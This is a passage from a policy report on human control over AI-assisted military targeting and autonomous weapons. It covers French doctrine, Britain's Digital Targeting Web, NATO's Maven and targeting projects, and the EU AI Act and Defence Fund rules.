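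Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat* recalls that France first acquired drones on condition that they were unarmed, then soon armed them, and asks how long the refusal of full autonomy will last. The precedent is imperfect, because a pilot still controls an armed drone and officers have their own reasons to want weapons that follow orders. France seems more likely to let commanders set ever wider areas and longer missions than to abandon its ban on full autonomy.

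### Automation that varies with the situation

In early 2025 the ethics committee published a second opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, which also covers decision support. Its list of possible uses includes "help with targeting, or even targeting", and it uses the same "or even" wording for decisions in planning and combat. Its example for targeting is limited to software that makes estimates of collateral damage more reliable and helps to choose a weapon.

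The committee says that only a person may assess a risk and accept or refuse it. A commander may reject the software's proposal based on experience, intuition or a conversation with the staff. The committee considers doubt about the software legitimate and wants a commander who is unsure to check whenever possible. This is a sensible protection against automation bias.

But the committee also wants tools that can offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a decision-maker is mentally overloaded. Overload makes it harder for an officer to question what the software proposes. Accepting the proposal may still be the best choice during a missile attack on a ship, but if the software proposes a building to bomb, it is usually better to wait.

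The most disputed passage is the sixth recommendation, which would let forces vary the automation of some functions as the command and its delegates see fit. Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° AE1*, argue that this seems to compromise France's earlier refusal of total autonomy. They credit Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, with noticing the shift. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul warned of what weapons engineers call "autonomy contracts", which he thinks raise problems very close to those of SALA. The Green deputy Jean-Louis Roumégas said French doctrine was not clear enough about weapons whose automation varies with circumstances.

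Pribetich replied that the 2025 opinion continues the 2021 one. He has a point, because the 2021 opinion already let the command set the level of control for each weapon and context. The 2025 opinion also requires tests and validation for defined uses, which should stop an officer from switching a weapon to an untested mode. But the emphasis has changed. The committee now argues that forces must be able to automate tasks in intense combat, for instance against saturation attacks, to maintain their speed and mass.

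The critics are right that France's position is unclear, though the lack of clarity dates from 2021. A drone could have one setting in which an operator confirms each attack and another in which it picks targets by itself, and neither setting would make it a SALA. The public texts do not specify how junior a "delegate" may be when choosing between the two settings. Saintoul and colleagues acknowledge that the committee does not speak for the government. The resolution they amended calls for a "public and transparent clarification" of France's position, and a list of who may choose each setting would be a good start.

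### AMIAD and its projects

AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, is largely responsible for putting these principles into software. It began work in May 2024 and answers directly to the minister. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), AMIAD had 105 staff at Bruz in Brittany when its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, spoke to deputies in January 2025, and it was aiming for 300 experts in 2026. The ministry planned to spend about €2 billion on AI by 2030, but the procurement directorate kept control of many of the programmes.

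Rondepierre sorts AI into office software, analysis that helps staff to understand and run operations, and software embedded in weapons and aircraft. For drones and loitering munitions, he said that the command could either approve the shot or, where jamming cuts the radio link, give the machine a clear order beforehand on the conditions for firing. The second option matches the definition of a SALIA. He said that the choice between the two was not his to make, and that AMIAD would have failed if commanders lacked the means to exercise their responsibility.

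Rondepierre also rejected as an illusion the idea that the technology is beyond its makers' control, since engineers know "very exactly" what their systems will do. The ethics committee was less confident in 2021, warning that machine learning relies on correlations that often mean nothing to a person, so its results can be hard to explain intelligibly. An engineer may well know how often a detector fails in tests without knowing why it failed on a particular truck. If Rondepierre is wrong, a commander who trusts his assurance will set wider limits than she should.

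Most of the publicly described French tools are for analysis. DeMAIA scans images from six cameras on the Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around equipment or people up to three kilometres away. Another tool sorts underwater sounds so that naval listeners can concentrate on the important ones. AMIAD also works with the army on defence against drones, including a gun with assisted aiming.

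AMIAD has a partnership with Mistral AI, the French developer of language models. Rondepierre said the ministry gains the company's expertise, while Mistral gains experience with material that few of its other customers have, such as satellite and hyperspectral images (which record many wavelengths of light). He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company. Interpreting satellite images is analysis, as defined earlier, but a mislabelled building can end up on a target list, as in Minab.

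Other projects are closer to the use of force. In June 2025 AMIAD and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation signed a research agreement on AI in air combat, according to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense*. Rondepierre had told deputies that he wanted to train algorithms in combat simulators before letting them fly a real aircraft. Under another project, Pendragon, the army is due by 2027 to deploy a force of robots coordinated by a collective AI.

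If the robots carry weapons, Pendragon will test the committee's rule that one machine may not send another beyond its mission. Robots that divide six vehicles on a road among themselves would comply. If one of them reported a seventh vehicle behind a farm, outside the mission area, the others would have to wait for a person's approval, and the force would lose some of the speed it was built for.

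The ministry wants to buy such systems faster. AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité pour la nation française* reports that the armed forces minister has designated defence AI an essential security interest, which allows exceptional purchasing procedures. The designation covers AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force. Faster purchasing is reasonable when drones change every few months, but it puts pressure on the testing and legal reviews that are supposed to keep a SALIA within its limits.

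### The Paris Declaration and the Franco-German proposal

France has tried to win other governments over to its position. On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, 27 states endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems (EEAS, 2025). They pledged not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command, and affirmed that human responsibility can never pass to a machine. The declaration is political, not legally binding. It had far fewer signatories than the summit's general statement on AI, which 60 states signed, including China and India, according to HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*.

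The drone over the wood would probably comply with the declaration, because a commander launched it and set its limits. As with the French ban, the declaration's protection depends mostly on what counts as human control.

In the UN talks, France and Germany propose to ban weapons that operate beyond human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions under conditions like the nine in the German concept. The drone would fall under the regulations. In the July 2026 debate, the centrist deputy Vincent Ledoux placed France, Germany, Britain and Japan between the United States, which considers existing law sufficient, and about twenty states, including Austria and Mexico, that want an immediate ban.

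This approach is attractive because military powers might accept it. Defenders of partial autonomy, such as the deputy Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, argue that it protects soldiers and makes the armed forces more effective. Ledoux feared that an ambitious treaty would bind only states that were already convinced and leave them at a disadvantage. Pribetich replies in his report that a treaty can change industry and military doctrine even in states that don't join it. That is plausible for landmines, which leave evidence in the ground, but less so for a software setting that nobody outside the army can see.

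The treaty Pribetich proposes would be stricter than French doctrine. He told the foreign affairs committee that effective control means a person can stop the weapon before it uses lethal force. A drone that attacks after jamming has cut its link, the case Rondepierre described, would not meet that standard, although it can be a SALIA under French doctrine. Pribetich did narrow the resolution in *Amendement n° AE20* (2026) by limiting its title to lethal weapons, so that it would not cover support equipment.

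France and Germany also define the weapons they want to ban differently. The German definition covers only weapons meant primarily for use against people, while the French one has no such limit. A weapon that rewrote its own rules to hunt tanks would be a SALA under the French committee's definition but not a LAWS under the German ministry's. The two governments can support the same generally worded ban, but a treaty would have to settle whether it forbids that weapon.

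## How far is Britain automating its targeting?

Britain plans to have software find, rank and pass on targets across all its armed forces. Its policy, like Germany's and France's, lets a commander control a weapon by setting its limits in advance, so nobody has to approve each attack. But while the German ministry wants human interaction "whenever possible", British planners, in documents from 2026, assume automation and then consider where people should be involved.

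### What must a person do?

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence (MoD) policy on military AI published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement might mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A drone that searches four square kilometres for a launcher, like the one in the French example, could therefore comply without anyone watching it.

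This wording excludes a weapon that nobody supervises or limits, so *Killing By Code*, a briefing from Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, is too harsh in calling it "vague to the point of meaninglessness". But the wording leaves open who judges what the context requires, and it contains nothing like the nine German conditions on duration, area and testing.

The MoD also maintains that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". What this rules out depends on how the term is defined. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee describes an earlier MoD doctrine, since withdrawn, that applied the term only to machines able to understand higher-level intent. Like the German definition of LAWS, this excluded almost any weapon an army could have built at the time. It would exclude fewer weapons today, because language-model agents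 can take an aim in plain words and break it into steps.

The Lords committee wanted a more practical definition. Its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction by an operator. The report also asked for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use. The government replied that caution was already embedded throughout its approach, according to Computer Weekly, and declined to adopt a definition. It had a practical reason to decline, because the launcher-hunting drone would be fully autonomous in the committee's sense, and the promise not to develop such weapons would then have ruled out something the 2022 policy allows.

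The MoD's internal rules on AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, date from November 2024 and apply to decision-support software as well as weapons. They require "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied rules on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Oversight could be a weaker requirement than involvement, because an officer who watches 20 drones and can recall any of them is arguably overseeing them all, but may have had no part in a particular attack.

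The strictest wording is in the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which describes for suppliers what the forces want from them.

| Source | Wording | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| MoD policy, 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Supervise the weapon or set its limits beforehand |
| Lords committee, 2023 (advice only) | Human control at every stage | Keep control from design through to use |
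| JSP 936, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | Oversee the system, to a degree that varies |
| Challenge Book, 2026 | Humans "in the loop" | Check the software's recommendations |

Only "in the loop" normally means that a person approves each attack, and the Challenge Book uses even that term confusingly. It calls for humans to "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this gives the decisions to the machine. The intended meaning is almost certainly that AI should augment human decisions, since operators validate the software's output in the example that follows. The MoD should still correct the sentence, because suppliers have to build something from it.

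### What does the Digital Targeting Web connect?

The MoD announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025, and the government's Strategic Defence Review set out the plan in June. The web is a set of linked services rather than a single system. It is meant to connect "sensors" such as radars and drones, "deciders" who judge what the sensors have found, and "effectors", which can be guns, aircraft or cyber tools.

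In a May 2026 briefing, POST, the British Parliament's science office, gave two hypothetical examples of the targeting web in use. In the first, a ship detects drones flying towards an island base and shoots some of them down. Staff at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to destroy the rest. In the second, a ground radar detects a possible tank, and the network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the software matches it to the best weapon nearby. The second example ends before anyone decides to fire, but POST describes the web as decision support for human operators, so presumably a person would decide.

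The government first promised more than £1 billion for the web. The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 allocated £1.8 billion, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). A basic working version is due in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Planners want it to improve Britain's ability to fight by 2030.

The plan is ambitious given the state of the ministry's computers. Noah Sylvia of the defence institute RUSI warned in its *How the UK will fight wars in the age of 'killer robots'* (2026) that some essential military programs are decades old and "don't connect to each other". The Digital Backbone, a separate programme that is supposed to carry the Digital Targeting Web's data, is behind schedule. DSEI Gateway News reported in *UK outlines key requirements for Digital Targeting Web* (2025) that the planners intend to reuse existing systems such as Strike Net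 and Nexus, which passes information between aircraft and ground units.

The Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the results of Britain's digital targeting web but has "limited authority to compel" the army, navy and air force, according to RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*. Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, also from RUSI, found significant progress by November 2026 but also gaps in implementation. It recommends testing the web at realistic scale. Such a test would also be the best chance to find out how well people review the web's output.

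The Challenge Book shows most clearly how much targeting work the forces want to hand over to software. The software must automatically identify targets from all available sources and present them without a user request. In the book's examples, it also ranks targets by risk and mission objectives, sends drones to monitor them, predicts enemy movements and helps match targets to weapons. Human operators validate the output and ensure it complies with the rules of engagement.

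Several of the requirements would help those operators. The MoD wants users to be able to trace information to its source, and records of decisions that nobody can alter. An investigator could then find out what an officer saw before approving a strike, which outsiders still cannot do for Minab.

The MoD also wants to remove people from the checking of software updates. It asks for "continuous autonomous reviews", so that the official responsible for safety need not rely on long assurance processes. Frequent updates make slow manual checks impractical, but if the reviewing software has the same blind spot as the software it reviews, the official will receive a report that shows no fault.

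The web is also meant to pass British targeting data directly to an ally's weapon, in order of priority. The Challenge Book requires common data standards for this, but they cannot determine which country's officer must refuse an unlawful strike. Each country may assume that the other has made the legal judgement.

### Asgard, the army's trial

The army's contribution to the web is Project Asgard, which links sensors, AI software and weapons. Soldiers tried a prototype during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* says a reporter at an MoD briefing that July described "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools" and AI-powered fire control. In January 2026 the MoD awarded contracts to 26 companies, including Oracle, BT and Faculty AI, under a new framework. The framework's tender focuses on the "Decide" part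 of the cycle.

The headline figures for Asgard are goals for the army's lethality. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) reported that the MoD spoke in 2025 of doubling it, and the aim has since grown to making the army ten times more lethal. These figures are not results from the Estonian trial, and they don't show how much time the software saves or how many of its recommendations are right.

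Ukraine's digital ministry reported that its Delta system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST. One European general told RUSI's researchers that he wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Advocates of automation can argue that people could never check so many.

A large headquarters could find enough people to review targets that can wait, if it thought the checks important enough. Ten minutes of human review for each of 3,000 targets comes to 500 hours, or about 42 people each working a 12-hour shift. Half an hour for each target would take 125 people. More reviewers would not help with a launcher that will drive away in three minutes, because there would still be only three minutes to check it.

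### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published slides it had obtained that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase is good evidence that some people planning British targeting want automation to be the normal case. It does not show that ministers have adopted this as policy or that any British system already works this way. It also does not specify whether the default is meant to cover the decision to strike or only the work before it.

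The phrase is harder to dismiss as one presenter's slogan because the MoD's published plans point the same way. The Challenge Book, which the MoD released in March, lists "Assume automation; prove trust" among its guiding principles and asks suppliers to design for operations at machine speed, but it also requires them to prove trust through security and transparency.

*Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post of 2 June, quotes a Financial Times report that some officials were already pushing to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper, "I always say there must be a human in the loop." He also indicated that machines might make targeting decisions by themselves in exceptional circumstances, whereas in the slides this is the norm.

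The team building the Digital Targeting Web has another principle, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". In RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August, Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill argue that this misunderstands what safeguards are for. In a passage quoted by UK Defence Journal, they write that legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps, and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object.

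They are right about checks meant to make someone stop and think. The comparison with friction works less well for checks that staff can do beforehand. If lawyers have already agreed which buildings are protected and marked them on a digital map, an officer can rule out a hospital as a target in a second, without phoning anyone. The principle is dangerous if the team uses it to decide which checks to keep, because the slowest check may be the one that identifies a school.

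Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war Britain would have too many targets to keep involving ministers and senior officials in individual strikes. They propose letting mid-level or even junior commanders authorise most attacks. Like "human by exception", this would help Britain handle the number of targets, but it would spread the decisions among more people instead of giving them to software. The RUSI researchers accept that some junior commanders would make bad decisions, but a person would still look at each strike.

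The researchers add that ministers should become more comfortable with delegation, or at least set more precise limits for targeting. Few ministers have had time to learn how to do either. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Wes Streeting is the third defence secretary since the start of the summer, and that the new government has "doubled down" on military AI.

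### Where would the exceptions be?

"Human by exception" could mean that software refers doubtful cases to a person, that the process continues unless a person interrupts it, or that people handle certain kinds of target and software handles the rest. The table shows how it might work at each step of an attack.

| Step | What the software would do by default | When a person would step in |
|---|---|---|
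| Find | Scan the data and mark possible targets | An analyst doubts a mark or searches by hand |
| Fix | Confirm what an object is when several sensors agree | The sensors disagree |
| Track | Move drones to keep the target in view | The software loses the target or detects civilians |
| Select | Approve targets that meet coded rules and a limit on civilian harm | The case is close to the limit or the site is on a sensitive list |
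| Engage | Send the order to a weapon | Someone vetoes the attack in time |
| Assess | Record the result | The images are unclear |

Armed forces already do something close to this when finding and tracking targets, and few people would want analysts to watch every minute of drone video. But at the fix step, nobody would check for an error that the sensors share, as with the drilling rig in the farmhouse example.

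Selection would change the most. The Challenge Book asks for "policy-as-code", meaning rules written in a form that software can apply. This works for a rule such as "no attack within 200 metres of a listed hospital", but not for proportionality, because the law has no formula for it. A commander could set a limit in advance, such as no expected civilian deaths, and have the software refer every other case to her. Applying that limit correctly would depend on an accurate estimate of who is in the building.

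Britain long ago accepted this kind of default at the engage step for defending ships. An earlier POST briefing cites Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles faster than an operator could. A veto is a reasonable safeguard against mistakes there, but it is a weak one when the target is a house and the operator has ten seconds to use it over a jammed radio link.

Having people review only the doubtful cases can catch more errors than having them rush through every case. In the earlier example, four reviewers who rushed through 1,000 nominations a day let 70 of the 100 wrong targets through. If the software instead refers only the 100 nominations it rates least certain, and these include 60 of the wrong targets, the reviewers have 29 minutes for each nomination and catch 80 per cent of those 60 errors, or 48. They miss the other 12, and the software does not refer the remaining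 40, so 52 wrong targets get through.

That is an improvement, but it depends entirely on the software's doubts being in the right places.

| Wrong targets among the 100 referred cases | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52 |
| 38 | About 70, the same as a rushed review of everything |
| 10, no better than a random choice | 92 |

The school in Minab would probably have been in the bottom row, because nothing in the outdated database marked the entry as doubtful. Entries that are wrong because of old records, shared sensors or a mistaken definition of a fighter tend to look certain. Before the MoD lets software choose which cases a person reviews, it should therefore measure how many planted errors the software refers, and add a random sample of the apparently certain cases to the review.

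Even in the top row, nobody would have judged the 900 targets that the software did not refer. Fewer errors might justify that if the targets were incoming missiles, but Heyns and Asaro consider it wrong when the targets are people, however accurate the software is.

### Does it fit the 2022 policy?

A weapon can operate "human by exception" and still comply with the 2022 policy, because the policy allows people to exercise control by setting limits beforehand. For example, a captain who switches on Phalanx in a sector the crew has checked provides human involvement suited to the context.

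A default of autonomy for all targeting does not fit the phrase "context-appropriate", which means that someone must look at the circumstances before deciding how much human involvement they call for. This skips that judgement and leaves others to argue for putting a person back, which an officer under pressure to strike faster is unlikely to do very often. The default would be easier to defend if it applied only after a named commander had approved it for one mission, area and type of target.

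The policy also has a gap that the web could widen. It covers *weapons* that identify, select and attack targets, while the web spreads those tasks over separate systems. A program in a headquarters could select a target and send the coordinates to a gun 40 kilometres away, which would fire at them. If no person approved the target in between, the program and the gun would together act as an autonomous weapon, although neither is one by itself. JSP 936 would still apply to the program, but it requires only appropriate oversight. The MoD could close the gap by applying the 2022 wording to any chain of systems that ends in an attack.

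Britain's policy on a treaty does little to clarify how far it is automating its targeting. In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the government said existing humanitarian law was sufficient without new binding rules. That is closer to the American position than to the Franco-German proposal, although the French deputy Ledoux grouped Britain with France and Germany. Existing law does apply to the targeting web, but relying on it instead of a treaty gives the government more reason to show how its forces comply.

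### Who checks the ministry?

The MoD had a panel of outside advisers on AI ethics, which could give opinions but not block a project. The Lords committee wanted the panel to examine how the forces apply the ministry's ethical principles in practice, but the panel has reportedly not met since December 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the MoD has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

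The change of name proves little, since a group of experts may include ethicists and could be more useful than a panel that rarely met. It matters more whether the new group sees targeting plans before the MoD signs contracts, and whether it publishes its advice. The timing is still poor, because the panel's last reported meeting was a month before the Asgard contracts and three months before the Challenge Book, so it had no chance to discuss either after its release.

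The MoD has given £100 million to Taskforce RAID, a unit meant to speed up the forces' adoption of AI. Drone Wars UK reports that ministers exempted it from "standard financial and procedural controls". Some of those controls may only slow down purchases, but the exemption is harder to justify if it extends to the ethical risk assessments under JSP 936.

Britain is also badly placed to learn from its mistakes. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the research charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the MoD for failing to record the civilian harm its forces cause. A study the MoD commissioned supports much of this criticism. According to Airwars, the study found that adequate systems to track, investigate and respond to civilian harm do not exist in Britain, have fallen into disuse, or would not cope with a larger war. The MoD has released a summary but will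 not publish the full study, which dates from November 2025.

Poor records are a serious problem for any force, and a worse one for a force that automates. Staff who make ten strikes a month may remember the one that went wrong, but software that contributes to hundreds a day improves only if someone tells its engineers which targets were mistakes. Under "human by exception", mistakes recorded as successes could also make the software less likely to refer similar targets to a person.

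## What have NATO, the EU and other European states decided?

No European organisation has made a binding rule that a person must approve each attack. NATO's governments have agreed on general principles and bought a platform that helps find targets. The EU has exempted military AI from its main AI law, though it refuses to fund a narrow class of autonomous weapons. Among individual states, Austria has led calls for a treaty, while Poland has just bought Maven for its own forces.

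### NATO's six principles

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. AI must be lawful, reliable and governable, as well as explainable and traceable. People must be responsible and accountable for it, and must take steps to reduce unintended bias. NATO applies the principles to every type of AI, so they cover the decision-support software that French and British rules on autonomous weapons leave out.

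NATO's principle on responsibility calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate levels of *human* judgement, but NATO's principle applies the word "human" only to responsibility. A government could therefore argue that an officer who answers for a strike satisfies the principle without having judged the target. NATO probably did not intend this, because its principle on governability also requires "appropriate human-machine interaction", but it did not define "appropriate".

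Governability also means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is useful when a drone leaves its search area, but less so when software recommends a school as a target because of an outdated record, since the software appears to be working normally.

Reliability may be the most demanding principle. It requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them throughout a system's life. A system built to detect launchers has such a use case, but a language model that can summarise reports, draft plans and suggest targets has no single use case, so NATO would have to test each use separately.

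In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO recognises this difference between narrow AI and models that can perform many tasks. It promises a network of test centres and more standards and templates for assessing systems, and lists accountability in human-machine teams among the problems that deserve attention. NATO also considers it vital to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". The six principles stayed the same, and the published summary adds no rule on which decisions a person must make.

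A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is meant to help put the principles into practice. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) describes it as a forum for allies and a focal point for NATO's work on responsible AI. A forum can spread good methods, but it is a weaker check than an authority that must approve a system before anyone may use it.

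### What may Maven do, and who approves its targets?

NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed. The user is Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by NATO's technology agency, NCIA, lists "intelligence fusion and targeting", battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions among the system's purposes. The system can use language models and other kinds of machine learning.

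NCIA did not say who approves the targets that Maven helps to find, and it announced no change to the approval rules in the 2021 targeting doctrine. Under those rules, the task force commander or a delegate approves targets, and the most sensitive ones need approval at a higher level. Formally, Maven supports human decisions, though it can influence which targets people see and in what order.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said this allowed its use "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". By late November it was open to everyone in Allied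 Command Operations, and in *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), Forces News expects it to spread to the rest of NATO.

David told a conference in Brussels that his team was connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". For example, a Norwegian aircraft might detect a vehicle, software at a NATO headquarters might rank it, and a Polish battery might fire at it. A member state can refuse to let its own forces carry out a strike, but this right is of little use if its officers receive only coordinates and a priority number. They would also need the image or message behind the recommendation, and time to examine it. NATO's principle of traceability supports giving them this evidence, but no NATO principle guarantees that they will have time to review it.

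Soldiers are also building new software inside the platform. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that there were almost 50 such applications and that David expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. Many of these tools will be harmless, such as one that fills in a daily report. But an officer who writes a small program to sort buildings by radio traffic has made a ranked target list and chosen its weights. If 200 applications each needed two weeks of testing, about eight teams would be busy all year. NATO would have to provide those teams or test many applications less thoroughly than its own principle implies.

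Some NATO officers are more cautious than the project's publicity. Vice Admiral Morley told the defence publisher Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He thought the key was to use AI to improve decision-making under clear constraints. David, by contrast, worries about a "frozen middle" of officers of his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He is right that slides are a poor way to follow a battle, but officers of that rank often run the staffs that check target files. NATO would lose some of that scrutiny if it treated their doubts about a recommendation as just resistance to change.

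### A switch in whose hands?

The purchase also made NATO dependent on an American supplier. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the purchase came during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Concern about this dependence returned in October 2026, when Ukraine accused the United States of slowing Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network. Palantir's Louis Mosley then said that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026).

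NATO's principles require that someone be able to deactivate the system, so the question is whether only NATO can do so. Even if that is the case, a supplier could gradually make the system less useful by no longer sending updates.

France and Germany opted out of Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a digest of the Euronews report. France has built its own command system, Arcadia, and tested it in a NATO exercise. General Patrick Justel of the French army asked whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. The digest also gives the price of NATO's contract as €480 million, but the US Army's 2024 Maven contract was worth $480 million, so someone may have confused the two.

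But opting out has a limited effect, because all 32 members have access to the alliance's system. A German general commands the centre that tested Maven in exercises, and the NATO version can run models from the French company Mistral AI. A French or German officer at SHAPE may well work from information Maven provides, even if the army at home does not.

### From ten thousand targets to one thousand

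A separate NATO project, Next Generation Targeting, would automate more of the work before a strike. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future methods, is working on the project, which would link members' national systems through AI. The command says this could reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 "critical engagements". It also plans to feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into what it calls the "automated targeting system". It says human judgement will remain "the ultimate authority".

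The filter could give reviewers more time for each target. If all the targets arrived in one day, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have less than a minute and a half for each of 10,000, but about 14 minutes for each of 1,000. However, the project is also meant to shrink staffs, and five people would have less than four minutes for each of the 1,000. People might not review the other 9,000 at all, in which case the filter would determine which enemy weapons the commander overlooks.

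The legal thresholds have the same limit as the coded rules in the British plans, because they cannot settle whether a strike is proportionate.

The project's goal is to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to collect and sort data and 20 for people to check the target. Software that cuts the data work to ten minutes would halve the total without shortening the checks. But if the data work takes 20 minutes and the checks take 40, even instant data work would save only a third of the time, and people would have to check faster to reach the goal. NATO should therefore measure the two parts separately, or its staff may reach the goal by giving up some of the judgement that the project promises to keep.

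NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) lists meaningful human control as an aim of responsible use and compares the targeting project to air traffic control. The comparison is more reassuring than it should be, because airliners transmit their identity and their crews want controllers to see them, while an enemy hides, jams and leaves decoys. The project was due for trials in June, September and October 2026, the last in a partly simulated event covering defensive and offensive operations.

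### Why the AI Act does not apply

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is supposed to ensure that AI in Europe is trustworthy and centred on people. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The exemption also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

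The legislators justified the exemption mainly by saying that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that they considered public international law a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption does not make any strike lawful, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply, as do national rules such as Germany's nine conditions.

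The word "exclusively" matters for companies with both civilian and military customers. Suppose a firm sells the same truck detector to a city for counting trucks and to an army for finding launchers. The firm must comply with the Act because it also sells the detector for civilian use, but the army's use remains exempt. If the firm builds a version only for the army, the Act does not apply to that version. It would apply if the police later borrowed the army's version to watch a demonstration.

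For high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay aware of automation bias, ignore the output and stop the system. Once those rules apply in full, EU law will protect job applicants from careless review of AI output better than it protects people on a target list. National rules can fill this gap, but of the three large military powers described earlier, only Germany has published a detailed list, and it covers weapons rather than programs that rank targets.

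A military version of the Act would be hard to pass, since governments want to keep control over defence. It would also have to avoid delaying purchases of simple defensive software. But common tests for targeting tools would help companies that sell to several armies. Finabel (2026), an organisation through which European armies cooperate, argues that the EU can become more competitive in military AI while reaffirming its commitment to ethical and lawful use.

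### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

The EU has one binding rule on autonomous weapons, which restricts what it can fund. The European Defence Fund has about €9.5 billion for joint research and development between 2021 and 2027. Under Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), the Fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging human targets. It can still fund early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Article 36's *The European Defence Fund* calls the regulation the first legally binding EU act to explicitly address autonomy in weapons.

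The table shows how the rule might apply to five projects.

| Project | Would the rule deny it money? |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself | No. It does not attack people, and it is a defensive countermeasure |
| A drone that hunts soldiers and gives nobody a way to approve or refuse an attack | Almost certainly, unless control over its launch counts as enough |
| The same drone with an optional setting in which an operator confirms each attack | Depends on what "possibility" means |
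| A drone that chooses among crewed rocket launchers by itself | Unclear, because it aims at vehicles but kills their crews |
| Software that ranks people for an officer to approve as targets | Probably not, because the software is not a weapon |

The third project is the most important, because much new hardware can work with or without human control. The drone qualifies for funding on a lenient reading of the rule, because a person *can* control it, even if the army that buys it never uses that setting. A stricter reading requires that control be possible in every strike against people, so the automatic setting would disqualify the drone. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The Commission could settle the matter by requiring developers to lock the automatic setting when the target is a person.

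The exception for defence raises a similar problem. It clearly makes sense for missile interceptors, but a company could also describe an automatic gun on a base's perimeter as a defensive countermeasure. That gun would shoot at people, who might include a lost farmer.

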